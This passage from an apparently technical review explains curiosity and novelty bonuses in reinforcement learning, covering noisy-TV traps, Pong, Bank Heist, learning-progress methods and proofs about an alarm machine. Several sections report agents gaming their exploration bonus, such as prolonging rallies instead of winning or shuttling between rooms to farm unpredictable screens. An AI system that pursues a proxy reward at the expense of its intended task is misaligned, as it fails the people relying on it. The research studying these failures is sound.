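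Pong shows more clearly how an agent can pursue the bonus without improving its score. In the ordinary Atari game, against the built-in opponent, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces rather than reward, and OpenAI likewise describes it as trying to prolong the game instead of winning. A plausible reason is that winning a point ends the rally and leads back to a familiar serve, just as losing one does, whereas in Breakout only failure brings back the familiar screen.

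The two-player version is a separate experiment and doesn't show an agent neglecting its task, because one agent controlled both paddles and every point it won was also a point it lost. The researchers called the game's reward meaningless in this setting and measured episode length instead. The agent learned to return the ball, and the rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agent's actions.

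The agents had no task reward to sacrifice, so none of these results is reward hacking in the sense used here. They do indicate what a large beta would encourage. An agent that put too much weight on the bonus would still play fairly well in Breakout, but in Pong it would have a reason to avoid winning.

### Did the designers put novelty on the path?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in many games because designers are good at guiding players through a task. Players usually see something new when they make progress, so an agent that looks for new things makes progress too. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

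The 2017 Mario experiments offer some support. An agent trained on curiosity alone in the first level covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training, while an agent trained from scratch on the third level, for more than three times as many iterations, covered only 42. The first agent evidently learned skills in the easy opening level that the later one required, as the game's designers intended.

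But even in a well-designed game, curiosity is of little use when new states are too hard to reach. When Pathak and colleagues continued to train the first agent on the third level, its average distance fell from 319 to 98. It kept reaching an obstacle it could not pass. Everything before the obstacle was already familiar, so the bonus almost vanished and the policy deteriorated.

Results also vary a good deal from game to game. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained several agents on three Atari games for 100 million frames each. The table gives the average task reward per step over all of training. Seaquest is a submarine game in which most useful actions earn points directly.

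| Game | Random play | Prediction-error bonus only | RND bonus only | PPO with task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.216 | 0.0003 |

In Breakout, both agents trained without task reward outscored the agent trained with it. In Seaquest, both scored close to random play and far below the agent trained with task reward.

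Matusch and colleagues also measured how varied each agent's screens were, how much information it gained about the game and how much influence it had over what appeared. The correlations between these measures and task reward ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout, from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because they had only seven agents per game.

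The low figures for Montezuma's Revenge are consistent with the success of bonuses there, because an agent that has found a reward has to go back and collect it in every game, which makes its screens less varied. The RND agent with task reward had the highest score but saw less variety than the RND agent without it. Novelty can lead an agent to a reward but be a poor measure of how well it plays afterwards.

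When the researchers pooled the three games with a Minecraft task, the variety of an agent's screens correlated at 0.54 with task reward and at 0.89 with similarity to human play, measured by the overlap between the screens that agents and people had seen. This fits a modest version of the designer explanation, in which seeking variety takes an agent to many of the places where people go, but not necessarily to the places where it can score points.

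The results in Tetris are harder to reconcile with it. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained Tetris agents on prediction error or on RND's bonus. The agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell over time. An agent with the opposite reward, for keeping the board in familiar states, learned to play almost perfectly. The results were similar in two Doom scenarios, where the agent that avoided surprise learned to dodge enemies' fireballs.

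Human design can't be the deciding factor, because people designed Tetris and Doom too. Berseth and colleagues distinguish stable environments, where little changes unless the agent acts with purpose, from unstable ones, which produce new situations on their own. In Mario, the agent must advance to see anything new, whereas in Tetris the blocks keep falling and a neglected board is more varied than a tidy one. The researchers chose their environments to be unstable, so these failures don't show how common the problem is. By their measure, only a minority of the Atari games they examined, including Assault and Space Invaders, were unstable.

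Curiosity alone achieves less in games without a set path. Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, lets the player gather materials, make tools and fight enemies in any order the materials allow. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), RND without task reward scored 2.0 per cent after a million steps, against 1.6 per cent for random play. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no visible score or stated goal. The adults did better than bonus-driven agents on all five measures of exploration, and agents trained on a reward tailored to the game did better on most of them.

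The adults had no score to guide them either, but they already knew what trees and pickaxes are for. A million steps is also little training for an agent that starts without that knowledge. Better bonuses may narrow the gap. In Craftax-Classic, a closely related game, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a new bonus that unlocked more achievements than RND or the bonus of Pathak and colleagues, again without task reward.

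Outside games, there may be no designer to make progress look new. Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated human figure to keep its balance in several settings, including at the edge of a cliff. Standing still looks much the same from one moment to the next, while falls vary widely, and the novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off. In many practical tasks, too, success means keeping something steady and failure produces surprises. A game that restarts from a familiar screen offers little novelty after a failure, but a broken machine or a spilled load may be quite new to the agent.

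*SENSEI* (2025) proposes using human knowledge to supply the missing guidance. A person at a desk would try the drawer and the objects on top, since any likely task would involve them, but a general novelty bonus doesn't favor them. SENSEI therefore uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to judge which images from an environment are interesting, and the agent learns to seek out similar situations. The agent still explores without a task reward, but its bonus now includes people's ideas of what is worth exploring.

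## A maze with a television: attraction to random noise

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which an agent stays in front of a television showing static because the randomness keeps its prediction-error bonus high. Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the games they tested, so they built an environment to produce it.

### The maze and the remote control

The environment was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only task reward was 1, for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, agents usually learned to reach it every time.

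The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested the bonus with inverse-dynamics features and with random features. The television slowed learning drastically, but in some runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues don't explain these recoveries, but the reward for reaching the goal may have outweighed the bonus from the television. As in the earlier example of a goal and a screen, a permanent bonus exceeds the task reward only if its weight is high enough. An agent might therefore spend a long time changing channels before it found the goal, then stop watching the television. In those runs the television delayed learning but did not cause reward hacking in the sense used here. The runs that never recovered are harder to classify, because the agents may not have reached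 the goal often enough to learn its value.

In the Doom experiment by Pathak and colleagues, inverse-dynamics features ignored the noise, but the agent's actions had no effect on that noise. If a television's picture changes only when the agent presses a button on the remote control, a new picture helps the embedding network identify the agent's action, as it is trained to do. The network converts each screen into features separately, so it can detect the change only if different pictures produce different features. Training therefore pushes it to encode the picture, and the forward model then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen channel.

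The television has since become a routine test of new bonuses. *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, for example, added a noisy region to a 256-by-256 grid and found that its agent still covered the whole grid.

### Four sources of prediction error

In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

1. The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
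2. The outcome is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
4. The predictor could represent the right answer, but training fails to find it.

An exploration bonus needs only the first source. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more experience would reduce it. Uncertainty due to randomness, which experience cannot remove, is called aleatoric. The third source can trap an agent even in a world with no randomness. If a door opens on a timer that the agent cannot see, the agent will find the door as unpredictable as a coin toss.

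RND changes what the network predicts, which removes the second and third sources but not the fourth. The target network never changes, so the right answer for a given screen is never random. The designers can also give the predictor the same architecture as the target, so a perfect match is possible.

To test how much this matters, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction problem. The new predictor had to forecast the random features of the next screen from the current screen and the action. The agent averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 8,152 for RND, and 33 in Private Eye, against 8,666. In Montezuma's Revenge, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Because of sticky actions, it could not predict whether its next step near a doorway would take it into the other room. The two possible screens look completely different, so the prediction error stayed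 high.

This is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the dance with the skulls. The behaviour persisted after training converged, the bonus for it could not fade, and PPO without any bonus averaged 2,497 points, about six times as many as the agent with the bonus. The randomness also came from a standard precaution in Atari research rather than a designed trap.

RND is immune to the noisy-TV problem when the television has a few channels, but not when it keeps showing new pictures. OpenAI wrote that its design made RND "immune" to the problem, but later experiments confirmed that RND agents can get stuck.

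### Subtracting the noise

One repair keeps the prediction-error bonus but subtracts the part that randomness causes. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the forward model two outputs for each pixel of the next screen: a prediction, and a variance that estimates how large the squared error will be. For each pixel, training minimises

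½ × squared error / variance + ½ × λ × log(variance)

A higher variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so it pays off only where errors stay large. With λ at 1, the sum is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. The bonus is then

squared error − η × variance

averaged over all pixels. With η at 1, noise that the network has learned to recognise earns nothing on average. In two of the experiments the researchers set η to 2, at which recognised noise should earn a negative bonus and repel the agent.

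Those two experiments used Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, with no task reward. An extra action replaced the next screen with grey photographs from the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The noise-subtracting agent scored higher than agents with RND, inverse-dynamics features or a plain pixel-prediction bonus. Without the extra action, the agents with RND and inverse-dynamics features did better, because they did not have to predict raw pixels. In a simpler grid world, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Adding this action made a plain curious agent visit far fewer states, but the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected.

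The method depends on distinguishing noise from the agent's own ignorance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will. The variance estimate may include errors that more experience would have removed. It is also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where an exploring agent most needs it to be accurate.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found a trap that was already present in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, the banks move to random positions, and the car can drop dynamite that explodes at an unpredictable moment. A curious agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. This raised its score,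 because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the agent covered much less of the maze. When the researchers subtracted the estimated noise, the agent explored more and scored less. A high score therefore does not always show that an agent has explored well. It is unknown how often such traps occur outside games, and the paper lists this as a question for future research.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

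Suppose a player bets that a die will show six, and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a player who knows the rules can explain it afterwards: the die must have shown some other number. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, use this example to argue that a bonus should measure how badly the agent explains an outcome after the fact, instead of how badly it predicted it. Their method works as follows:

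1. A generator network sees the state, the action and the outcome. It produces a list of numbers, the hindsight representation, which should contain only what was random.
2. A second network receives the state, the action and the hindsight representation, and reconstructs the outcome.
3. A third network estimates how much the hindsight representation reveals about the state and the action.
4. The bonus is the reconstruction error, multiplied by a weight, plus the estimate from the third network.

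Without the third network, the generator could copy the outcome, which would make reconstruction perfect everywhere and leave the agent no reason to explore. But most outcomes depend partly on the state and the action, so a copy contains information about them, which raises the third network's estimate. Jarrett and colleagues prove that in the ideal case where the networks have learned everything they can, the bonus is zero even for random events.

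They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts learned features of future screens, and tested it in a maze with four checkpoints. The agent saw only the squares around it and received no task reward.

| Noise in the maze | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Explore with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four checkpoints | All four | All four |
| Blocks that move at random | Little beyond the first two | Whole maze | Whole maze |
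| Random pixels on a quarter of screens | Worse than with moving blocks | Worse than with moving blocks | As good, but slightly slower |
| Random pixels when the agent does nothing | Trapped at once | Much worse | As good as without noise |

RND coped with the moving blocks but not with pixel noise, which fits the explanation that the number of different pictures matters.

With sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, and adding the task reward helped only a little. With hindsight, it found most of the rooms whether or not it received the task reward. Without sticky actions, it did equally well with and without hindsight, so the randomness must have caused the difference. Across the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, again with sticky actions, hindsight improved the score in most games, although each result comes from a single run.

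In Bank Heist, Jarrett and colleagues report that the trap ruined BYOL-Explore's score and that hindsight greatly improved it, whereas the trapped agent of Mavor-Parker and colleagues had scored well. The two groups used different agents and learning algorithms, and neither result shows whether the trap generally lowers scores. Jarrett and colleagues also treated the score as a measure of exploration, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had warned against in this game.

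### Paying for improvement

The third repair returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement in the model. The simplest version measures the model's error on a transition before and after updating the model. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, object that the error after the update is a poor estimate of the irreducible error, because it comes from a single sample and is accurate only once the model has nearly finished learning.

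Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, use a second network to average over such samples. Their algorithm, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), has a dynamics model that predicts the next screen and an error model that predicts how wrong the dynamics model was before its latest update. At each step:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the next screen and the task reward.
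2. The algorithm calculates the dynamics model's current error, defined as the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual screens.
3. It stores the transition in one memory. In a second memory of fixed size, it stores the screen, the action and the error, discarding the oldest entry when the memory is full.
4. The bonus is the error model's prediction minus the current error. Until the second memory is full, the bonus is zero.
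5. The agent learns from the task reward plus beta times the bonus, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.
6. After every N steps, the dynamics model trains on the first memory and the error model on the second. The errors in the second memory date from before this update, so the error model learns what the previous dynamics model would have got wrong.

Because the bonus is a difference between log errors, it measures proportional improvement. If the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.04 and the dynamics model's current error is 0.02, the bonus is log(0.04) − log(0.02), or 0.69. A fall from 0.0004 to 0.0002 gives the same bonus. On pure noise, the predicted and current errors are equal on average, so the bonus fluctuates around zero.

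Hou and colleagues relate the bonus to information gain, the amount by which new data change the model's beliefs about its own parameters. Under their assumptions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least as large as a fixed multiple of it. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof gives only a lower bound, which doesn't rule out a large bonus for a small gain. The analysis also assumes that noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and the researchers say it is difficult to extend without this assumption.

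They also prove that averaging is necessary, because comparing the current error with one earlier error can produce a negative bonus even when the model has learned something.

Bhaskara and Wang reward the agent for the improvement its model has yet to make. They start from an ideal bonus that would equal, after every update, the model's total improvement on all the transitions the agent has visited. Without discounting, the bonuses for any one transition add up to the model's error when the agent visited it minus the error at the end of training. Their bonus is therefore the current error minus an estimate of the final error, which a second network learns from the errors that remain after each update. Schmidhuber's two bonuses approximate the same formula. The first sets the final error to zero, and the second replaces it with the error after a single update. In a deliberately simple test,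 a small grid world with some random transitions, the new bonus trained a more accurate model, and trained it faster, than prediction error, visit counts or RND.

### A coin flip and a corridor

In an idealised example, an agent can either press a button, after which a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, or enter an unfamiliar corridor, which always shows 1. The agent's model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, so each has a squared error of 0.25. The button's error never changes, because 0.5 is already the best prediction. Suppose that the corridor's error falls as the model learns, and is 0.25/n on the nth visit.

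The other methods need similar assumptions. Suppose that RND's error on a picture is 0.25 divided by the number of times it has appeared, that the error in the noise estimate and the reconstruction error both fall as 0.25/n, and that the hindsight penalty is negligible. LPM updates its networks after every visit and gives no bonus on the first, because it has no earlier error to compare with.

| Method | Coin: visits 1, 10 and 100 | Corridor: visits 1, 10 and 100 |
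|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 |
| RND | 0.25, about 0.05, about 0.005 | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 |
| Noise subtraction | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 |
| Hindsight | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 | 0.25, 0.025, 0.0025 |
| LPM | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.11, 0.01 |

The LPM figures are differences between logarithms, so only comparisons within that row are meaningful.

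With gamma at 0.99, a prediction-error bonus of 0.25 at every step is worth 25 in total. Flipping the coin forever therefore beats walking to a goal ten steps away, which is worth 0.90, whenever beta is above 0.036. With RND, noise subtraction or hindsight, the attraction wears off. By the hundredth flip, the bonus is at most 0.005, less than the 0.009 that the agent loses by delaying the goal for one step, even with beta at 1. RND gives about twice as much bonus for the coin as for the corridor because it has two pictures to learn. If the screen had a million pictures, RND would give a bonus close to 0.25 for almost every press, and the trap would last about as long as with prediction error.

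LPM never favours the coin, but it also gives the agent no reason to enter the corridor for the first time, because its bonus starts only when the model has begun to improve. In practice, the error model generalises between similar places, so the first visit may earn some bonus. Even so, a bonus for progress is probably a weaker incentive to try new places than a bonus for novelty.

### How well learning progress worked

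Hou and colleagues first compared how quickly different bonuses stop rewarding noise. They used pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and its bonus was higher for the random pairs until then. EDT, a bonus for being far from the states already visited in an episode, remained higher for the random pairs.

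The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. In one version a wall showed random pixels, and in another the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM agents visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. According to the paper's text, LPM also led in the version without noise, but by the paper's own numbers EDT visited more states there, 1,276 compared with about 1,269 for LPM. The LPM number is calculated from its reported average of 1,347.6 over the three versions.

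A third test used Mountain Car, in which the agent drives a car in a valley between hills. The researchers divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random observations instead. The table shows six of the seven methods. "Ensemble" trains several models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. On noise, this disagreement fades as all the models learn to predict the same average.

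| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |

The drop from 91 to 13 per cent for inverse-dynamics features shows the size of the remote-control problem. Noise subtraction did much worse than in its inventors' own tests, though a competing group implemented it here. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the other six methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain, since there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 percentage points.

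With task rewards included, LPM had the highest score in four of six Atari settings (three games, each with and without noise). Noise reduced its score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, the best method in Space Invaders without noise, scored zero when noise was available. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM earned its first substantial score within 20 million steps, while the competing methods needed at least 40 million to reach a similar score. This is evidence of faster early progress, but 20 million steps is a small fraction of the training used for RND's best-known results.

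## An alarm and a display: which bonuses favour information over variety

An agent may stay in front of a television because of its bonus or because its networks learned badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett ruled out the second cause in their October 2026 preprint, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by training no agents. They described a small imaginary machine in full and calculated which policies would earn the most bonus from it. The machine gives no task reward, so the results are about whether a bonus leads to good exploration, not about reward hacking.

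### The machine

The machine has a display and an alarm. The alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses one of two modes, and it cannot switch later:

- If it inspects, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then stays dark.
- If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent does not get that answer.

After startup, the agent observes the display and the alarm in turn. A working display shows a digit and a colour. The agent sets the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the colour is as random as a coin toss. The agent knows these rules from the start, and they don't depend on what the alarm does, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can observe the alarm in both modes.

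Inspecting therefore seems the better way to explore, because the agent learns an answer and misses only coin tosses, which it could make for itself.

### When one record can replace another

To make this judgement precise, Viteri and colleagues compare the records of actions and observations that two policies produce. They call each possible version of the machine a world. There is one world for every time at which the alarm might ring, and one in which it never does. The comparison works as follows:

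1. A decoder takes the record of policy A and produces an imitation of the record that policy B would have produced. It may use random numbers, but it does not know which world it is in.
2. In each world, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the real record give to any event. The decoder's overall error is its error in the worst world.
3. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a long enough record of A can imitate any finite record of B as accurately as desired.
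4. Policy A explores strictly better if this is true and the reverse is false.

An inspecting agent's record passes this test because the decoder can copy the alarm observations, compute which buttons the playing agent would have pressed, and choose the colours by coin toss.

The reverse fails because a playing agent's record doesn't always determine what inspection would have shown. Suppose a playing agent has heard nothing for 1,000 steps. Its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never, so any decoder that predicts the inspection result from that record has an error of at least one half in at least one of the two worlds. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later still. If an agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

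This is a demanding standard. For bonuses that depend on beliefs, Viteri and colleagues give the silent world a probability of one half, the earliest ringing time one quarter, the next one eighth, and so on. After ten silent alarm observations, a playing agent should put the chance that the alarm will still ring at only about 1 in 1,000. Averaged over the worlds, it eventually knows almost as much as an agent that inspected, so the permanent loss appears only in the worst case.

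A small change to the machine would remove this weakness. If playing it also muted the alarm, the agent would never learn the answer, even on average. The count, surprise and empowerment bonuses would still favour playing, as the calculations below show.

### Counts and surprise

The count bonus in this analysis is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation the agent has already made n times. It comes from the pseudo-count formula, applied to a simple model with only four possible observations. A dark display and a silent alarm produce the same observation, so an inspecting agent sees almost nothing else and can earn a bonus of at most about 16.4 in 64 steps. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button earns roughly 23, because the two colours make its observations more varied.

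Viteri and colleagues prove that, at every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. The number 64 is convenient for the proof, and the same may be true at shorter horizons. Over an infinite run, neither the total bonus nor the average per step can rank the policies, because the total is infinite and the average is zero for all of them.

The bonus for each colour fades as it should. Fading was enough in the earlier example of a goal and a screen, because the agent could leave the screen once its bonus had faded. Here the choice at startup is permanent, so the agent cannot go back for the answer.

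A surprise bonus rewards observations that the agent considered improbable. One version, called Shannon, gives minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent assigned, so a fair coin toss earns one bit. Information gain instead rewards the agent according to how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about which world it is in. The table gives the expected bonus, in bits, from each of the first observations.

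| Observation | Surprise, inspecting | Surprise, playing | Information gain, inspecting | Information gain, playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second alarm | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

At startup, inspection shows the answer and a random colour, while playing shows a random digit and a random colour. Both give two bits of surprise, but only inspection gives any information about the alarm. From then on, playing gives at least as much surprise at every step. The best policies therefore skip inspection at every discount factor between zero and one. Viteri and colleagues prove the same for a second surprise bonus, Square, which is the negative of the probability.

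Researchers who study idealised agents had noticed this attraction to noise long before. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent he had proposed two years earlier might stare at a detuned television forever. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note that in a world without noise, seeking surprise amounts to seeking knowledge, because only ignorance can make an observation seem unlikely there.

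Aslanides also demonstrated the problem in a thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), by putting a source of random observations next to the agent's starting square in a grid world. Agents with the Shannon and Square bonuses stopped exploring and watched the noise, while an agent with an information-gain bonus explored normally. The new proof shows that every optimal policy for these surprise bonuses has this problem on the alarm machine.

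### Influence over what comes next

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence a future observation. It is the amount of information the last observation would give about a sequence of actions the agent chose in advance. A working display gives one bit of empowerment, because its digit shows which of two buttons the agent pressed. A dark display gives none, and neither does the alarm, because the agent cannot affect it.

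Half of all observations come from the display, so playing earns an average of half a bit per step in the long run, while inspecting earns zero. Every optimal policy therefore plays, whether the agent maximises this average or its discounted return, and however many actions the imagined sequence contains. The proof covers only sequences fixed in advance and judged by their last observation, so other versions of empowerment could behave differently.

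Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in separate examples with only two worlds, where the average case and the worst case lead to the same ranking. In one example, the bonus rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over states. The agent can run a test, which takes it to a state that reveals which world it is in, or make a random move, which takes it to one of two states with equal probability. The random move spreads visits more evenly over repeated runs, so every policy that maximises the bonus chooses it, and the agent learns nothing about which world it is in.

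### Three small lessons against one large one

Even a bonus based on changes in belief can favour the less informative choice. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three of them, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth.

Viteri and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs. One is information gain. Of the other three, the Brier reward sums the squared changes in the worlds' probabilities, the Absolute reward sums the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities' square roots. The table gives undiscounted totals.

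| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the Absolute reward, learning one bit moves half of the probability from the worlds ruled out to the others. The total change is 1, however many worlds remain, so three separate bits earn 3. Learning everything at once raises one world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a total of only 1.88. With either the Hellinger or the Absolute reward, the agent prefers the three bits at any discount factor of 0.9 or more. Yet both rewards favour inspection on the alarm machine, so passing that one test doesn't show that a bonus is sound in general.

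Without discounting, the totals for information gain and the Brier reward depend only on the agent's beliefs at the beginning and the end, so learning the same thing in stages cannot increase either one.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that an ideal agent seeking information gain learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and does not mistake noise for information. Viteri and colleagues require more, because they also count opportunities that existed at the start but that the agent has since lost, such as the fourth bit.

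### When information gain is enough

The main positive result is that undiscounted total information gain increases whenever exploration becomes strictly better by their test. This result holds when the possible worlds, actions and observations are finite in number and the agent initially gives every world a nonzero probability. If some policy can reproduce the records of all the others, the policies that gain the most information are exactly those that can do so. The same is true of the Brier reward.

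The number of worlds matters because the bonus is an average over worlds, while the test depends on the worst one. If the least likely world has a probability of 1 per cent, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any world. The alarm machine has no least likely world, so the average error can vanish while the error in some world stays large. Inspecting and playing both eventually gain two bits of information, so they are equally good without discounting. With discounting, inspecting is better because it provides information sooner.

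Discounting can also undermine the result. Suppose an agent can either learn one bit now or wait 70 steps and learn that bit and another. Waiting is the better exploration, since the test allows extra time. But with gamma at 0.99, the two later bits are worth 2 × 0.99^70, or about 0.99, which is slightly less than the one bit available now. Agents trained on games normally use a discount factor, so the guarantee does not cover them directly.

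In practice, agents also cannot track the probability of every possible world. Caron and colleagues discuss approximations such as ensembles of neural networks. The proof assumes exact beliefs, so an agent that uses an approximation could still mistake noise for something it can learn.

As an alternative, Viteri and colleagues propose scoring a policy directly by how badly its records imitate those of other policies. This score respects every strict improvement even when the number of worlds is infinite, but they prove that no algorithm can calculate it for every policy. Their small planning experiments gave mixed results. A simplified version left a lower worst-case error than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 sets of worlds. An earlier benchmark of ten sets, which measured success differently, produced five ties and five losses.

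The preprint is new, and the researchers disclose that AI assistants contributed to the proofs. The mathematical results come with formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This check can't confirm that a formula matches the published bonus it is meant to represent.

### The same bonuses in agents that learn

In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea (2024) simulated agents that had to learn their surroundings from experience, again without a task reward. Each environment had 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states each. Some rooms moved the agent at random, while others were hard to leave or had many exits.

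Once they had learned enough, agents seeking surprise spent most of their time in the random room. They still covered the environment and learned its structure well in the first 2,000 steps, because they could explore elsewhere before settling there. Agents can't recover in this way with the alarm machine, so the same fault does more harm.

Agents seeking empowerment explored poorly and failed to discover all four rooms. They avoided unfamiliar regions because they could not yet predict what their actions would do there, which is a different reason from the one that applies to the alarm. When the researchers gave them an accurate model of the whole environment, they spent most of their time in the room with many exits.

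Agents rewarded for information gain did best overall at covering the environment and learning its structure, while those rewarded for novelty spread their visits most evenly. The information-gain agents eventually began to behave almost randomly, because they had little left to learn and their bonus had approached zero. Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses do approach zero. By then, the bonus would hardly have distracted the agents from a task reward, if there had been one.

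## Many games at once: when adding the bonus raises or lowers the score

A bonus that helps in Montezuma's Revenge may be useless or harmful in a game where rewards come every few seconds. People with a new task often can't tell in advance which kind of game it resembles, so they need to know how a bonus performs when the same settings are used across many games.

### Sixty games under one learning algorithm

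Early results were hard to compare because each bonus came with its own learning algorithm and amount of training. For example, the original pseudo-count agent trained on 100 million frames, and the RND agent on 1.97 billion. Therefore, in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) gave every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames per game, with sticky actions and five runs of each method.

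The comparison covered four bonuses. One was RND, and two were pseudo-counts based on different density models: CTS, which the 2016 study had used, and PixelCNN, a neural network. The fourth was ICM, the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues, with inverse-dynamics features. The baseline agent used epsilon-greedy exploration, and its share of random actions fell from 100 to 1 per cent over the first million frames. The agents with bonuses took random actions on the same schedule, so they differed from the baseline only in the bonus. The comparison also included NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus.

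As is common practice, the researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games. The table gives average scores after 200 million frames in the seven games, including Montezuma's Revenge, that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard to explore because of their sparse rewards.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
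| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

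In Montezuma's Revenge, three of the four bonuses raised the score roughly sixfold, though RND did hardly better than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games, no bonus clearly beat epsilon-greedy, and all four did worse than it in Gravitar. The averages for Private Eye differ widely but are unstable. PixelCNN led there with 26,765 points after 100 million frames, then fell to less than half that.

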